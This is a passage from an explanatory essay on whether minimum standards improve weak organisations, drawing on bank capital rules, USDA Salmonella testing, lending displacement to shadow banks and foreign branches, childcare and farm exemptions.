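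In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, even after allowing for economic conditions and the bank's size. The effect was stronger in countries with large budget deficits. A minimum standard may therefore be enforced least when the most organisations fall below it. The American deadlines are meant to prevent this, and supervisors told GAO that the scheme helped state officials close banks despite strong pressure to wait.

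India's central bank has run a scheme with the same name since 2002. A tougher version, introduced in 2017, also counted bad loans and persistent losses as triggers, which is close to what GAO had recommended. By early 2018 it covered 11 of the country's 21 state-owned banks. Viral Acharya, then a deputy governor of the central bank, defended the scheme in a speech that October, arguing that healthier banks were making up for the loans that weak ones no longer made. He was defending his own institution's policy, which the government wanted eased. Several banks left the scheme in early 2019 after the government put in new capital. Their ratios recovered, but it is hard to credit the restrictions for this because taxpayers paid for the recovery.

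### A bank that met every ratio

Silicon Valley Bank never entered Prompt Corrective Action. At the end of 2022, its parent company reported a common equity ratio of about 12%, nearly twice the 6.5% that a well-capitalised bank needs. But the bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it carry bonds at their original cost if it intended to hold them to maturity. Its unrecognised losses on those bonds were about $15 billion, compared with total equity of about $16 billion.

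On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, the day the authorities closed the bank. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw them. The Federal Reserve's own review (Barr 2023) found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough, and that 31 of their criticisms were still outstanding when it failed.

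The law lets a supervisor downgrade a bank for reasons other than capital, such as failing to correct a bad rating for management or liquidity. But a well-capitalised bank can drop only one category, to adequately capitalised, so a supervisor could not have used this power to demand a capital restoration plan from Silicon Valley Bank.

Regulators have since proposed or made several changes, and most of those from 2025 loosen the rules. The FDIC's 2022 manual required banks owned by the very largest groups to have a supplementary leverage ratio of 6% to count as well capitalised. A December 2025 amendment replaced that condition with a smaller buffer, and eCFR no longer lists it. In November 2025 regulators proposed letting small banks skip the risk-weighted tests with a leverage ratio of 8%, down from 9%. In October 2025 two of the agencies proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or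 unsound" practice, which could make it harder for them to act on problems other than capital.

A July 2023 proposal would have tightened capital rules by making banks with more than $100 billion of assets count unrecognised losses on bonds they might sell, but regulators had not adopted it by the end of 2025. It would not have covered bonds held to maturity, where most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were.

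### What the automatic steps can do

The deadlines seem to have helped most before the restrictions began, when banks that could still earn or raise money had a reason to do so. Evidence from 1992 suggests that some did. The required plan rarely saved a bank that was already well below the capital minimum, but the 90-day limit made it harder for supervisors to leave such a bank open indefinitely. The limit also gave the FDIC time to find a buyer, and FDIC officials told GAO that the advance notice brought higher bids.

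The automatic steps came too late because they required supervisors to act only after losses had reduced the capital ratio. In the year or two before that, when a bank could still be repaired, supervisors had the same discretion that auditors had found disappointing in 1991. A trigger based on bad loans would have helped with many of the banks that failed after 2008. It would have missed Silicon Valley Bank, whose problem was bonds that had little risk of default but were bought at the wrong price. A regulator that relies on fixed triggers therefore also has to keep looking for the risks they leave out.

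## Did food-safety rules improve the worst plants or close them?

Capital rules for banks rely on a ratio that can look healthy until shortly before a bank fails. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adopted a rule for meat and poultry plants that combined two kinds of standard. A performance standard limited how many of a plant's samples could test positive for the bacterium *Salmonella*, and a process standard required each plant to write its own hazard plan.

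### Three chances to pass

USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) introduced the rule in stages (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002, *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*). All plants had to follow written cleaning procedures from January 1997. Hazard plans and *Salmonella* tests began in January 1998 for the largest plants, in January 1999 for those with 10 to 500 employees, and in January 2000 for the smallest.

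In a chicken plant, inspectors took one carcass off the line on each of 51 operating days. The plant failed if more than 12 of the 51 carcasses tested positive. After one failure, it had to act to meet the standard, and after a second, it had to reassess its hazard plan. After a third, FSIS could suspend inspection, which would shut the plant down.

Ollinger and Bovay explain in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that FSIS set its limits so that a plant with the industry's baseline level of contamination had an 80% chance of passing. Allowing three failures protected plants from bad luck. If the samples are independent, a plant where 20% of carcasses carry *Salmonella* will fail about one sample set in five, but three in a row less than 1% of the time. A plant with a true rate of 30% will fail about four sets in five, and three in a row about half the time.

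FSIS would tighten its contamination limit only if contamination fell across the industry, so a plant that wanted the limit to stay lax had no incentive to beat it unless a customer asked it to.

### Which plants closed

Muth and colleagues found that the number of federally inspected plants slaughtering cattle, pigs and other red-meat animals fell from 920 in 1996, before the rule, to 851 in early 2000, after its introduction.

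| Size of plant | Left, 1993–96 | Left, 1996–2000 | Entered, 1993–96 | Entered, 1996–2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very small (under 10 employees or $2.5 million in sales) | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small (10 to 500 employees) | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large (over 500 employees) | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The second period was probably somewhat longer than the first, which makes its exit rates look worse. If the second period lasted four years and the first lasted three, the first period's exit rate for very small plants would scale up to about 16.7%, still below the second period's 19.9%. Under the same assumption, the yearly exit rate for small plants would have fallen.

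Muth and colleagues also estimated that, allowing for age, region and other characteristics, very small plants were 35 percentage points more likely to leave than large ones, and small plants 55 points more likely. These figures look too high, since the actual exit rates differed by only 15 to 18 points and the comparison depends on the single large plant that left. They are also weak evidence of the rule's effect, because smaller plants were already leaving faster than large ones before the rule.

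Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation…*, compared plant closures before, during and after the rule's introduction. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was being introduced than before, but less likely afterwards, so the rule may have hastened some closures that would have happened anyway. It had little effect on poultry plant closures during its introduction, though it may have had some later.

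None of this shows that the closed plants were the dirty ones. The 2002 study had data on plants' size, age and location but not on their contamination. It also counted a plant as leaving if it stopped slaughtering but kept processing meat, or moved to state inspection, which lets a plant sell only within its state.

Compliance costs don't settle the question either. *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, a survey by USDA's Economic Research Service, estimated that complying added roughly 2 cents a pound in variable costs and about 2.5 cents in fixed costs in cattle slaughter. Small plants had fewer pounds over which to spread fixed costs, but they also did less to comply. In interviews by Muth and colleagues, large plants reported installing steam pasteurisers and hiring as many as 20 more quality-control staff. The smallest plants typically gave an existing employee, often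 the owner, an extra hour of duties a day. Many smaller plants stopped making seasonal and ethnic products to avoid writing a plan for each one. These differences fit the worry that a weak firm helps to set its own minimum under a process standard.

### A court removes the sanction

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed three sets of tests that allowed positive results in no more than 7.5% of samples. FSIS gave it until 25 October 1999 to meet the standard or show that its controls were adequate, according to the trial court's account in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*, published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The company promised to meet the limit within 180 days but did not explain how. Supreme Beef sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

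In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for Supreme Beef, which was bankrupt by then. According to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), the court accepted that the *Salmonella* was already in the meat when it reached the plant, and held that the law did not let USDA regulate the condition of raw materials before the plant processed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001) explains that *Salmonella*, unlike a deadlier strain of *E. coli*, did not count as an "adulterant", a contaminant that makes meat illegal to sell.

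The court objected that the standard covered a bad result whatever the cause, but this is what makes a performance standard useful. A grinder can't easily remove *Salmonella* from raw beef, but it can test deliveries or buy from cleaner slaughterhouses, and the 7.5% limit gave it a reason to do so. Without the limit, a grinder that kept its own equipment clean could keep buying contaminated meat.

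FSIS continued testing for Salmonella, but a plant could now fail three times in a row and stay in production. Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* reports that USDA promised an in-depth review of any grinding plant that failed two sets of tests, and that it still expected to be able to close plants that broke other legal requirements.

### What happened to contamination

Ollinger and Bovay cite an estimate that by 2000 the 1996 rule was preventing 190,000 illnesses a year from *Salmonella* in chicken. But the share of chicken samples testing positive then rose from 9% in 2000 to 14% in 2005.

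The court ruling can't fully explain the results for chicken, because producers of other meat lost the same threat of closure and contamination in their products fell over the same years. The share of positive samples dropped by 59% in ground beef, by 72% in steers and heifers, and by about half in pigs and cows.

FSIS then put pressure on chicken plants in stages. In 2004 it announced closer oversight of plants that failed. In 2006 it sorted plants into three categories: Category 1 for six or fewer positive samples out of 51, Category 2 for seven to 12, and Category 3 for those that failed. It warned that it would publish names unless 90% of plants reached Category 1. Fewer than 90% did, and in March 2008 FSIS began listing Category 2 and 3 plants on its website.

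Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010 and grouped them by how often they had met the Category 1 standard before 2004. "Good" plants had met it every year, and "poor" plants in no more than half of the years. Ollinger and Bovay then estimated how each group's share of positive samples changed after each step, allowing for the time trend, product recalls and other influences.

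| Step | Good plants | Intermediate plants | Poor plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004: closer oversight | +5.9 points | −1.0 (not significant) | −5.1 |
| 2006: categories and the threat of publication | −6.7 | −7.9 | −6.7 |
| 2008: names published | −4.0 | −6.2 | +0.1 (not significant) |

Ollinger and Bovay conclude that weak plants responded mainly to oversight and better plants mainly to publicity. The conclusion about weak plants is less secure than it looks, because they grouped plants by past results. Regression to the mean would also make the good plants worse and the poor ones better in 2004, which is the pattern in the first row. Another of their estimates deals with this problem better. Plants' rebound after a failing year was about five points larger after the 2004 announcement than before it, so closer oversight probably did help somewhat.

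The second half seems more convincing. Every group showed a large fall after the threat of publication, and the good and intermediate plants showed a further fall after actual publication. Many of these plants had customers who cared about safety. About two-thirds of chicken plants already had contracts with stricter safety terms than the government's. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that the plants that stayed on the list sold to less demanding buyers, so being named did them little harm.

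The study had no chicken plants outside the scheme to use as a comparison. Pig and ground-beef plants faced the tougher oversight but not the listing, and they showed no effect, though their contamination was following a different trend. The study does rule out the explanation that average contamination fell because dirty plants closed, since it compares each plant with its own earlier record. This matters because 74 of the 300 federally inspected chicken plants counted between 1999 and 2017 closed or switched to state inspection (Bovay, 2024, *Shaming, stringency, and shirking*).

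Some official figures do less to account for chance. The Poultry Site's *Effects on Food Safety Performance in Chicken Slaughter Establishments* (2017), which reports on a USDA study, gives the odds of improvement as about 7 to 1 for mediocre plants and 49 to 1 for poor ones. Even without any policy, poor plants would have had better odds than mediocre ones because of regression to the mean.

### When the standard became stricter

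In July 2011 FSIS lowered the limit from 12 positives to five and began listing only the plants that exceeded it. If a stricter minimum standard improves the worst performers, the worst plants should have improved most.

Bovay compared test results just before and just after each change in the rules. He estimates that the start of public listing in 2008 reduced positive results by about 55%, but that the 2011 change increased them by about 140%. Middling plants improved, while plants with a poor record got worse, perhaps because they thought they could not meet the new limit. The 140% refers to a jump at the time of the change, and the average rate of positive results still fell from 6.8% in 2008 to 2011 to 4.2% in 2011 to 2015. Estimates made this way can also include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as buyers' requirements.

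Ollinger, Lim and Evans, in *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, found less damage. They divided 164 plants into fifths by past results. Only the second-worst fifth improved after the 2011 change, by 3.6 points, and that result was weakly significant. The better plants already met the new limit comfortably. The worst fifth needed to improve the most but showed no significant change. Ollinger and colleagues suggest that these plants may have found it cheaper to fail, since FSIS had no formal way to penalise them.

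The two studies differ on whether the worst plants deteriorated, but neither found that the stricter limit improved them when it took effect. The gap between the best and worst fifths of plants narrowed from 13.3 points in 2008–09 to 2.8 in 2012–14, and Ollinger and colleagues think regulation may have contributed. But they ranked the plants using results that included 2008 and 2009, so regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap anyway.

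*Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017), an earlier USDA report that Bovay also worked on, was more positive about the policy as a whole. According to ERS, which published the report, the share of samples testing positive fell from about 14% to 2% between 2006 and 2014, and 75% of the decline coincided with the listing policy and the 2011 standard. But Ollinger, Lim and Evans note that infections from chicken, about 310,000 a year, had held steady for several years. The tests recorded whether a carcass had any *Salmonella*, but not how much.

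### Giving up partway through

Bovay also found that a pass mark can weaken a plant's incentives before testing ends. If a plant needs six or fewer positives out of 51 to be in Category 1 and gets its seventh on day 30, nothing it does over the next 21 days can put it in that category. Bovay compared plants that had just lost their chance of meeting a threshold with plants that could still meet it.

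Before FSIS published names, plants' results worsened after they missed the threshold. Between 2008 and 2011, when missing it put a plant on the public list, results did not worsen significantly afterward. The worsening returned after the limit became stricter in 2011. Bovay can't observe effort directly, but reduced effort is a natural explanation, because inspectors picked the carcasses at random and the plants had no obvious reason to become dirtier just after missing the threshold.

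He recommends publishing each plant's actual score, so that every positive test counts, or fining or otherwise sanctioning the worst performers. A plant already on the public list has little more to lose, and either change would help with that.

A strict customer can impose the missing penalty. The National School Lunch Program accepts no *Salmonella* in its ground beef. Bovay cites his earlier study with Ollinger, which found evidence that producers paid more attention to *Salmonella* when making beef for schools. If so, these plants already knew how to make cleaner beef and did so when the buyer insisted. Some meat plants apparently lacked only a reason to use the capacity they had, unlike the weakest schools, which often seemed to lack capacity.

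### A plant that stayed open

After the court's ruling on *Salmonella*, FSIS could still act against insanitary plants. That power covered a Boar's Head factory in Jarratt, Virginia, which made liverwurst, ham and other ready-to-eat meats. State employees inspected the factory for FSIS under a cooperative agreement, according to the federal review quoted in Marler's *FSIS confirms that the Boar's Head Plant it inspected for years was a hot mess*.

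Federal assessors warned in 2022 that violations at the Boar's Head factory could affect its ability to produce safe food if it did not deal with them adequately, but they ended the same paragraph by saying that no follow-up visit was necessary. Marler, a lawyer who brings food-poisoning cases, published the passage in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?* The government later released 69 reports of violations there, including live and dead insects, mildew, and black and green mould, according to Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak*.

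Between May and November 2024, liverwurst from the factory caused an outbreak of *Listeria*, another dangerous bacterium. MEAT+POULTRY's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with 'inadequate sanitation practices'* (2025) gives the final toll as 61 people ill in 19 states, of whom 60 were hospitalized and 10 died. FSIS suspended inspection in July, according to its *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), and the company announced in September that it would close the factory.

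The review, published in January 2025, blamed inadequate sanitation. Inspectors had found meat and fat from the previous day on equipment, condensation dripping onto exposed food, and broken flooring that could hold moisture. USDA's inspector general had already opened an inquiry into how the department handled the repeated violations, according to Henderson (2024), in *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation Into How it Handled…*

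Boar's Head was a different kind of failure from Supreme Beef, where FSIS tried to stop the company but a court prevented it. At Jarratt, inspectors recorded the problems and the authorities had the power to stop production, but they used it only after people had fallen ill. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were similarly slow to act. One outbreak can't show how often this happens, because plants that fix their violations don't make the news.

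### An attempt to restore the sanction

In 2021, FSIS began work on a new framework for *Salmonella* in poultry. Bovay says the main ideas were to test flocks before slaughter, tighten the requirements for controls inside plants, and treat *Salmonella* as an adulterant when the level was high or the strain especially dangerous. The last idea would have let FSIS enforce a limit on the final product, a power close to the one it lost in 2001.

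The department published a formal proposal in August 2024 and withdrew it in April 2025, saying it needed to assess its approach further. The withdrawal left raw chicken under the older system of hazard plans, *Salmonella* tests and published categories.

### The plan, the test, the publicity or the threat

The early fall in illness came when hazard plans, *Salmonella* tests and the threat of closure were all new, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The plans alone were probably not enough. Chicken plants had them throughout the years when contamination rose, and the largest improvement came after 2006, when the main new pressure was the prospect that FSIS would publish test results. That pressure depended on the tests, but testing alone hadn't prevented the earlier rise.

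The evidence is strongest for publicity, though it worked least well on the plants that most needed to improve. Closer oversight probably helped some of them. The threat of closure is the hardest to judge because the court removed it after only a few years, and contamination in beef continued to fall without it. But the worst chicken plants did not respond to publication in 2008 or to the stricter limit in 2011, which suggests that they needed a penalty that their customers were not going to impose.

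## Does business move to suppliers the standard does not cover?

A harsher penalty might have made the worst chicken plants improve, or it might have sent their customers to other suppliers. To judge how much this displacement matters, an evaluator needs to know what share of the activity that covered organisations give up moves to uncovered ones, and how risky it is there.

Suppose the standard leads covered organisations to give up *A* units of activity that each cause harm *h*. A share *d* of that activity moves to uncovered suppliers, where each unit is *k* times as harmful. The standard then removes *Ah* of harm and adds back *dkAh*, so it reduces total harm only if *d* × *k* is less than 1. If a third of the activity moves, total harm rises only if uncovered suppliers are more than three times as risky. If 90% moves, it rises even if they are only 12% riskier. This calculation leaves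 out any safety improvement in the business that stays and any harm to customers who end up with no supplier.

The best measurements come from banking, because researchers can often see when one lender cuts back and another expands.

### Foreign branches in Britain

In the 2000s, Britain's bank regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%, and changed it over time. These minimums applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. Foreign banks could also lend in Britain through branches, but their home regulators set the minimum for those, typically a flat 8%.

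Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches from 1998 to 2007. A regulator might raise the capital requirement for a bank whose loans are going bad, and such a bank might cut its lending anyway. This seems not to have happened much in Britain, where the regulator based its decisions on banks' organisation, systems and reporting, and changes in a bank's write-offs did not predict changes in its requirement.

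A 10% increase in a bank's capital requirement, for instance from 11% to 12.1%, cut its lending by roughly 7%. These banks met the higher requirement by shrinking their assets, as the large European banks did in 2011.

To find out where the lending went, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They then isolated the changes in those banks' lending caused by their capital requirements. When the requirements reduced the banks' lending by 1%, the branch's lending rose by about 3%. The branches were much smaller than the banks, so the changes have to be compared in pounds rather than percentages.

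| | Regulated banks | Foreign branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 104 | 173 |
| Average lending | £9.5 billion | £0.63 billion |
| Total lending | £988 billion | £109 billion |
| Change | −1%, or −£9.9 billion | +3%, or +£3.3 billion |

About a third of the lost lending therefore reappeared at the branches. Even in the most precise of the paper's six versions of this estimate, the reported significance level implies a range of very roughly 12% to 50%. The estimate also leaves out lending from abroad and borrowing on the bond market, so Aiyar and colleagues regard a third as a lower bound on total displacement, although they expect the branches to account for most of it.

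Several foreign banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain, and preliminary results suggested that they shifted loans from the subsidiary's books to the branch's. This effect was larger than the shift between unrelated banks.

Other regulated banks showed no significant response when a competitor's requirement rose. The branches that took over some of its lending had the lower requirement, unlike in the best case of the invented accident example. Nobody measured whether the branches' loans were riskier, but because only a third of the lending moved, those loans would have had to be about three times as risky to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely for banks that still had to meet the international minimum.

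### Mortgages and company loans

Lending can also move to shadow banks, which take no insured deposits and face much lighter rules. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) found that shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Banks cut back most where regulation constrained them most, and shadow banks replaced some of that lending. In the paper's model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and better technology for about 30%.

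The 60% is the share of the new lenders' growth that regulation caused, while the British third is the share of lost lending that was replaced. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a rule could cause all of a small rival's growth while moving very little business to it.

Moving a mortgage to a shadow bank also doesn't necessarily move the risk that the borrower will default. Shadow banks sell most of their mortgages soon after making them, largely with government-backed guarantees that protect investors against default, and banks sell many of theirs the same way. The main new risk is that the shadow bank itself may fail, since it typically relies on short-term credit to fund loans until it sells them.

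*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) has better evidence on risk. It uses confidential regulatory records from 1993 to 2014 that show who held each part of large American corporate loans shared by several lenders. These records allow a comparison of banks that held parts of the same loan in the same year. If a bank with little capital sells its part and a bank with more capital keeps its own, the quality of the loan can't explain the difference.

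Banks with less capital were more likely to sell loans, especially when a loan was in trouble and the rules required more capital against it. Nonbanks bought a significant portion of these loans. When the average capital ratio of the banks in a loan was 2.1 percentage points lower (one standard deviation), nonbanks' share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher. On a $100 million loan, nonbanks would typically hold about $26.4 million instead of $23.1 million.

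A bank may be short of capital because it is badly run, and bad management could itself affect how many loans it sells. So Irani and colleagues also studied the American version of Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Details of the American rule unexpectedly left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company lending. Those banks also sold more loans, and nonbanks again filled the gap.

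In the 2008 crisis, companies whose loans had more nonbank funding found it harder to renew their credit, and the prices of those loans fell further. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher before the crisis accounted for about 19% of the average price fall. The damage was worst where the nonbanks were of a kind that could lose their own funding quickly, such as hedge funds and securities dealers. Nonbanks with stable funding, along with well-capitalised banks, bought some of the loans that others were selling, but not enough to stop prices from falling.

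The harm therefore depended on how the new lender raised its money. Irani and colleagues do not judge whether nonbank lending is good or bad overall, because it may also make credit cheaper or spread risk better in normal years.

### Private credit

This worry now concerns private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. In 2013, American regulators issued guidance discouraging banks from lending to companies that already had very large debts. Irani and colleagues cite a study by Kim, Plosser and Santos, which found that the guidance drew nonbanks into lending to these companies and that the nonbanks may have borrowed from banks to make the loans.

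Two of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, withdrew the guidance in December 2025. One reason they gave was that it had greatly reduced banks' share of the market and pushed the lending outside regulation.

Some of the risk can return to the banks. Fillat, Landoni and colleagues (2025) found that bank loans had funded much of private credit's growth, and warned that this indirectly exposes banks to riskier borrowers (*Could the Growth of Private Credit Pose a Risk to Financial System Stability?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Boston).

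The capital rules encourage banks to lend to companies through funds instead of directly. Suppose a bank has to hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. If it lends $100 million to ordinary companies, the loans count in full and it needs $8 million of capital. If a fund makes those loans instead, with $40 million from investors and $60 million from the bank, the bank's loan to the fund may count at only 20% of its value when it is structured in the right way. The bank then needs $0.96 million.

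The fund's investors lose their $40 million before the bank loses anything, so this is less of a loophole than it looks. In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*, Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein examined business development companies, a large group of American private lenders. Measured by bank rules, these lenders' typical capital ratio was about 36%, and it fell only modestly under a severe stress test. In this case, at least, the business moved to firms with much higher capital ratios than the banks that gave it up.

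Officials can't yet say whether that is true of the whole market, because many private funds publish little about their loans. The Bank of England began an exercise in December 2025 to see how private lenders and the banks that fund them would behave in a severe downturn, and planned to publish the final results in early 2027.

### Taking risks in another country

A bank may also obey a strict rule at home and take its risks elsewhere. In *When the cat's away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell examined loans by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks tended to have lower lending standards abroad if their home country restricted their activities more tightly or made it easier for new banks to enter the market. The pattern was stronger where home supervision was less efficient. In *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, Popov (2012) concluded that reducing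 risk in one market may simply push it into another.

This is weaker evidence about minimum standards than the British study. Higher capital requirements at home were less strongly associated with risky lending abroad than the other rules were. Easier entry isn't a minimum standard, and more competition at home could have pushed banks to take risks abroad even if they weren't trying to avoid regulation. The study also doesn't express the result as a share of the risk that banks gave up at home, so it can't show how much of a standard's benefit the foreign lending cancelled.

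But it identifies a problem the other studies would miss. The business stayed with a bank covered by its home regulator, and only the location of the risk changed. A regulator that checked only the bank's domestic loans would see an improvement.

### Childcare centres

When a bank cuts its lending, companies and households may find another lender, but parents who lose a childcare centre have fewer choices, and the alternatives can be much worse.

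American states set minimum standards for childcare centres, such as how many children each worker may look after and how much education a director must have. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) followed individual centres and local markets as states changed these rules. They compared each centre and market with itself over time, so fixed differences between strict and lenient states do not affect the comparison.

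Hotz and Xiao found that stricter rules reduced the number of childcare centres, especially in poorer areas. Allowing each worker one fewer infant cut the number by around a tenth. The rules also raised the quality of the remaining centres, especially in richer areas, as measured by whether a centre was accredited by a national association, a standard well above the legal minimum. They also found signs that some demand moved to home-based care, where one person looks after a few children in their own house, usually under lighter rules.

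Whether a family gains or loses from a stricter staffing ratio depends partly on its income. Suppose a childcare worker costs $36,000 a year. Reducing the number of infants per worker from six to four raises the cost per infant from $6,000 to $9,000. Families that can afford the extra $3,000 get more attention for their children, which they may have wanted to pay for anyway, but the others lose places they were willing to use. If most families in the area can't afford it, the centre may close, and even those who could have paid lose their places.

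Childcare is the clearest case of a minimum standard that helps some users and harms others. Both groups faced the same rule at the same time, and a difference between them predicts how each would fare. In the banking studies, it's much harder to identify who gained from safer banks and who lost a loan. As in Leland's model, some buyers would rather keep the cheap option. But parents choose for a child who can't judge the care, so their willingness to accept a cheap centre doesn't prove it was good enough.

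In *Accidents Will Happen?*, Currie and Hotz (2004) used survey data and death records and found that requiring childcare centre directors to have more education reduced accidental injuries to children. The same requirement also pushed some children out of regulated care, as did frequent inspections and limits on the number of children per worker. They conclude that these children faced a higher risk of injury.

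The minimum standard can therefore prevent more injuries than it causes and still make the worst-off children less safe. Neither an average across all children nor a study of only the centres that stayed open would show this.

### Farms below the limit

Lawmakers sometimes exempt some suppliers from a standard, and business can then move to them. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which Congress passed in December 2010, led to the first national safety standards for growing fruit and vegetables. They cover things such as irrigation water, manure and workers' hygiene. The standards do not apply at all to farms that sell $25,000 or less of produce a year.

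A larger farm can qualify for a partial exemption if its food sales average less than $500,000 a year over three years, adjusted for inflation. More than half of those sales must go directly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. The farm must still give buyers its name and address, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw the exemption if it links the farm to an outbreak.

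Supporters of the exemption argued that compliance would burden small farms most, because much of the cost is the same however much a farm sells. They also argued that local buyers know the farmer. The second argument is weaker, because knowing a farmer doesn't reveal whether the irrigation water is contaminated. But small farms supply only a small part of the country's produce, so exempting them may reduce overall safety only slightly.

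The amount could grow if farms choose to stay small. Suppose a farm with $480,000 of sales could win a new customer worth $40,000 a year. At a 10% profit, the farm would earn $4,000 a year from that customer. If crossing the limit adds $12,000 a year in costs, the farm would do better to refuse. It would need $120,000 of new sales to break even, so the rule discourages modest growth much more than rapid growth.

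It is hard to tell how many farms respond like this. Averaging sales over three years makes the limit less abrupt, sales vary with harvests and prices, and a farm may stay small for many other reasons. Large buyers often demand a safety audit whatever the law requires, so the exemption is less valuable to farms that want to supply them.

Pig farms are a closer test because farmers can control the number of animals more precisely than the value of a harvest. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found evidence that American pig farms stayed below the size at which stricter pollution rules applied. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a similar pattern in France, where several labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees and unusually many companies had just under that number. Both studies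 suggest that produce farms near the limit would try to stay below it, although neither shows how many would.

An organisation that deliberately stays too small for a minimum standard to apply causes a kind of displacement that is easy to miss, because no customer leaves a covered supplier.

### When displacement is small, or does some good

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues later found limits to displacement in the mortgage market. Shadow banks can easily replace banks in making loans that they can sell, but not loans that the lender has to keep, such as mortgages too large for the government-backed buyers. Banks can also respond to a higher capital requirement by selling more of their loans and continuing to lend. After allowing for both responses, the economists found that changes in capital requirements affected lending much less than disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans.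 Some of what looks like displacement by regulation may therefore depend on how easily lenders can find buyers.

Li, Lu and Zheng (2024) studied regulatory changes that made lending cheaper for nonbanks. Total mortgage lending did not change, and almost all of the mortgage business that banks lost went to nonbanks. Banks with other lines of business then lent more to small firms in the same areas, at lower rates, and more small businesses opened. The cause, though, was an advantage given to nonbanks, not a stricter minimum standard for banks. A bank that gives up mortgages because it is short of capital may have no money left to lend to small firms.

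Cochrane (2017), in *fintech and shadow banks*, argues that moving loans out of banks can make the financial system safer. Banks face capital rules because they fund themselves with deposits and other short-term debt, which people can withdraw in a panic. The growth of nonbank lenders shows that lenders don't need deposits. If a lender funds itself with shareholders' money or long-term debt, the original reason for the capital rule largely disappears.

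This argument is good for some nonbanks, such as the private lenders with capital ratios of 36%, but poor for those that rely on short-term debt, and the 2008 evidence shows that the difference matters. Seru (2019), who worked on the mortgage studies, argues that any analysis of a banking rule should examine its effects on both banks and shadow banks. That seems right, since a study of banks alone can't show where a loan went.

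### What predicts the size

Displacement tends to be large when customers have a close substitute that the rule does not cover. British companies could borrow from a foreign branch that already lent to their industry. Aiyar and colleagues expected less lending to move to lenders based abroad, because lending to most companies requires local knowledge. Home-based childcare is a less close substitute for a childcare centre, but parents who have to work may use it anyway, so displacement can still happen when the alternative is clearly worse.

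For business to move, the rule must also have a boundary that suppliers can stay outside, such as a national border, a legal form or a size limit. Whether a lender was a subsidiary or a branch meant little to a British borrower, but it determined whose capital rules applied. The boundary matters less if someone else imposes the standard on both sides of it, as large food buyers do through their audits.

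Business also has to be easy to move. Irani and colleagues found that banks short of capital sold shares in ordinary loans, which had an active market, but not shares in credit lines, which few investors wanted to buy. The effect was smaller when they included the 1990s, before the market for shares in ordinary loans had developed. Banks also sold mainly the loans of companies they had no close relationship with. The foreign groups in Britain could move business most easily, since they only had to transfer a loan from one part of the group to another.

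Regulators can change some of these conditions. Under Basel III, countries agreed that when one of them raises its countercyclical buffer, a type of capital requirement, the others will apply the increase to their own banks' lending there. This should prevent most of the shift in lending that Aiyar and colleagues measured, but only for that requirement and only while the other regulators cooperate.

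## Do organisations improve, or only their measured results?

An organisation that must meet a minimum standard and can't move its business elsewhere may still find it easier to raise its score than to improve. A cut-off encourages this because it rewards effort on whatever is closest to the threshold and easiest to change.

Suppose a school has 100 pupils, 57 pass the state test, and the minimum pass rate is 60%. A teacher could spend the spring on three pupils who just missed the pass mark. The same effort might teach more to three pupils far below it, but they would still fail and the school's pass rate would not change. The school could also find a reason to exempt five failing pupils, which would raise its pass rate to exactly 60% (57 out of 95). Or staff could change wrong answers on a few answer sheets after the test.

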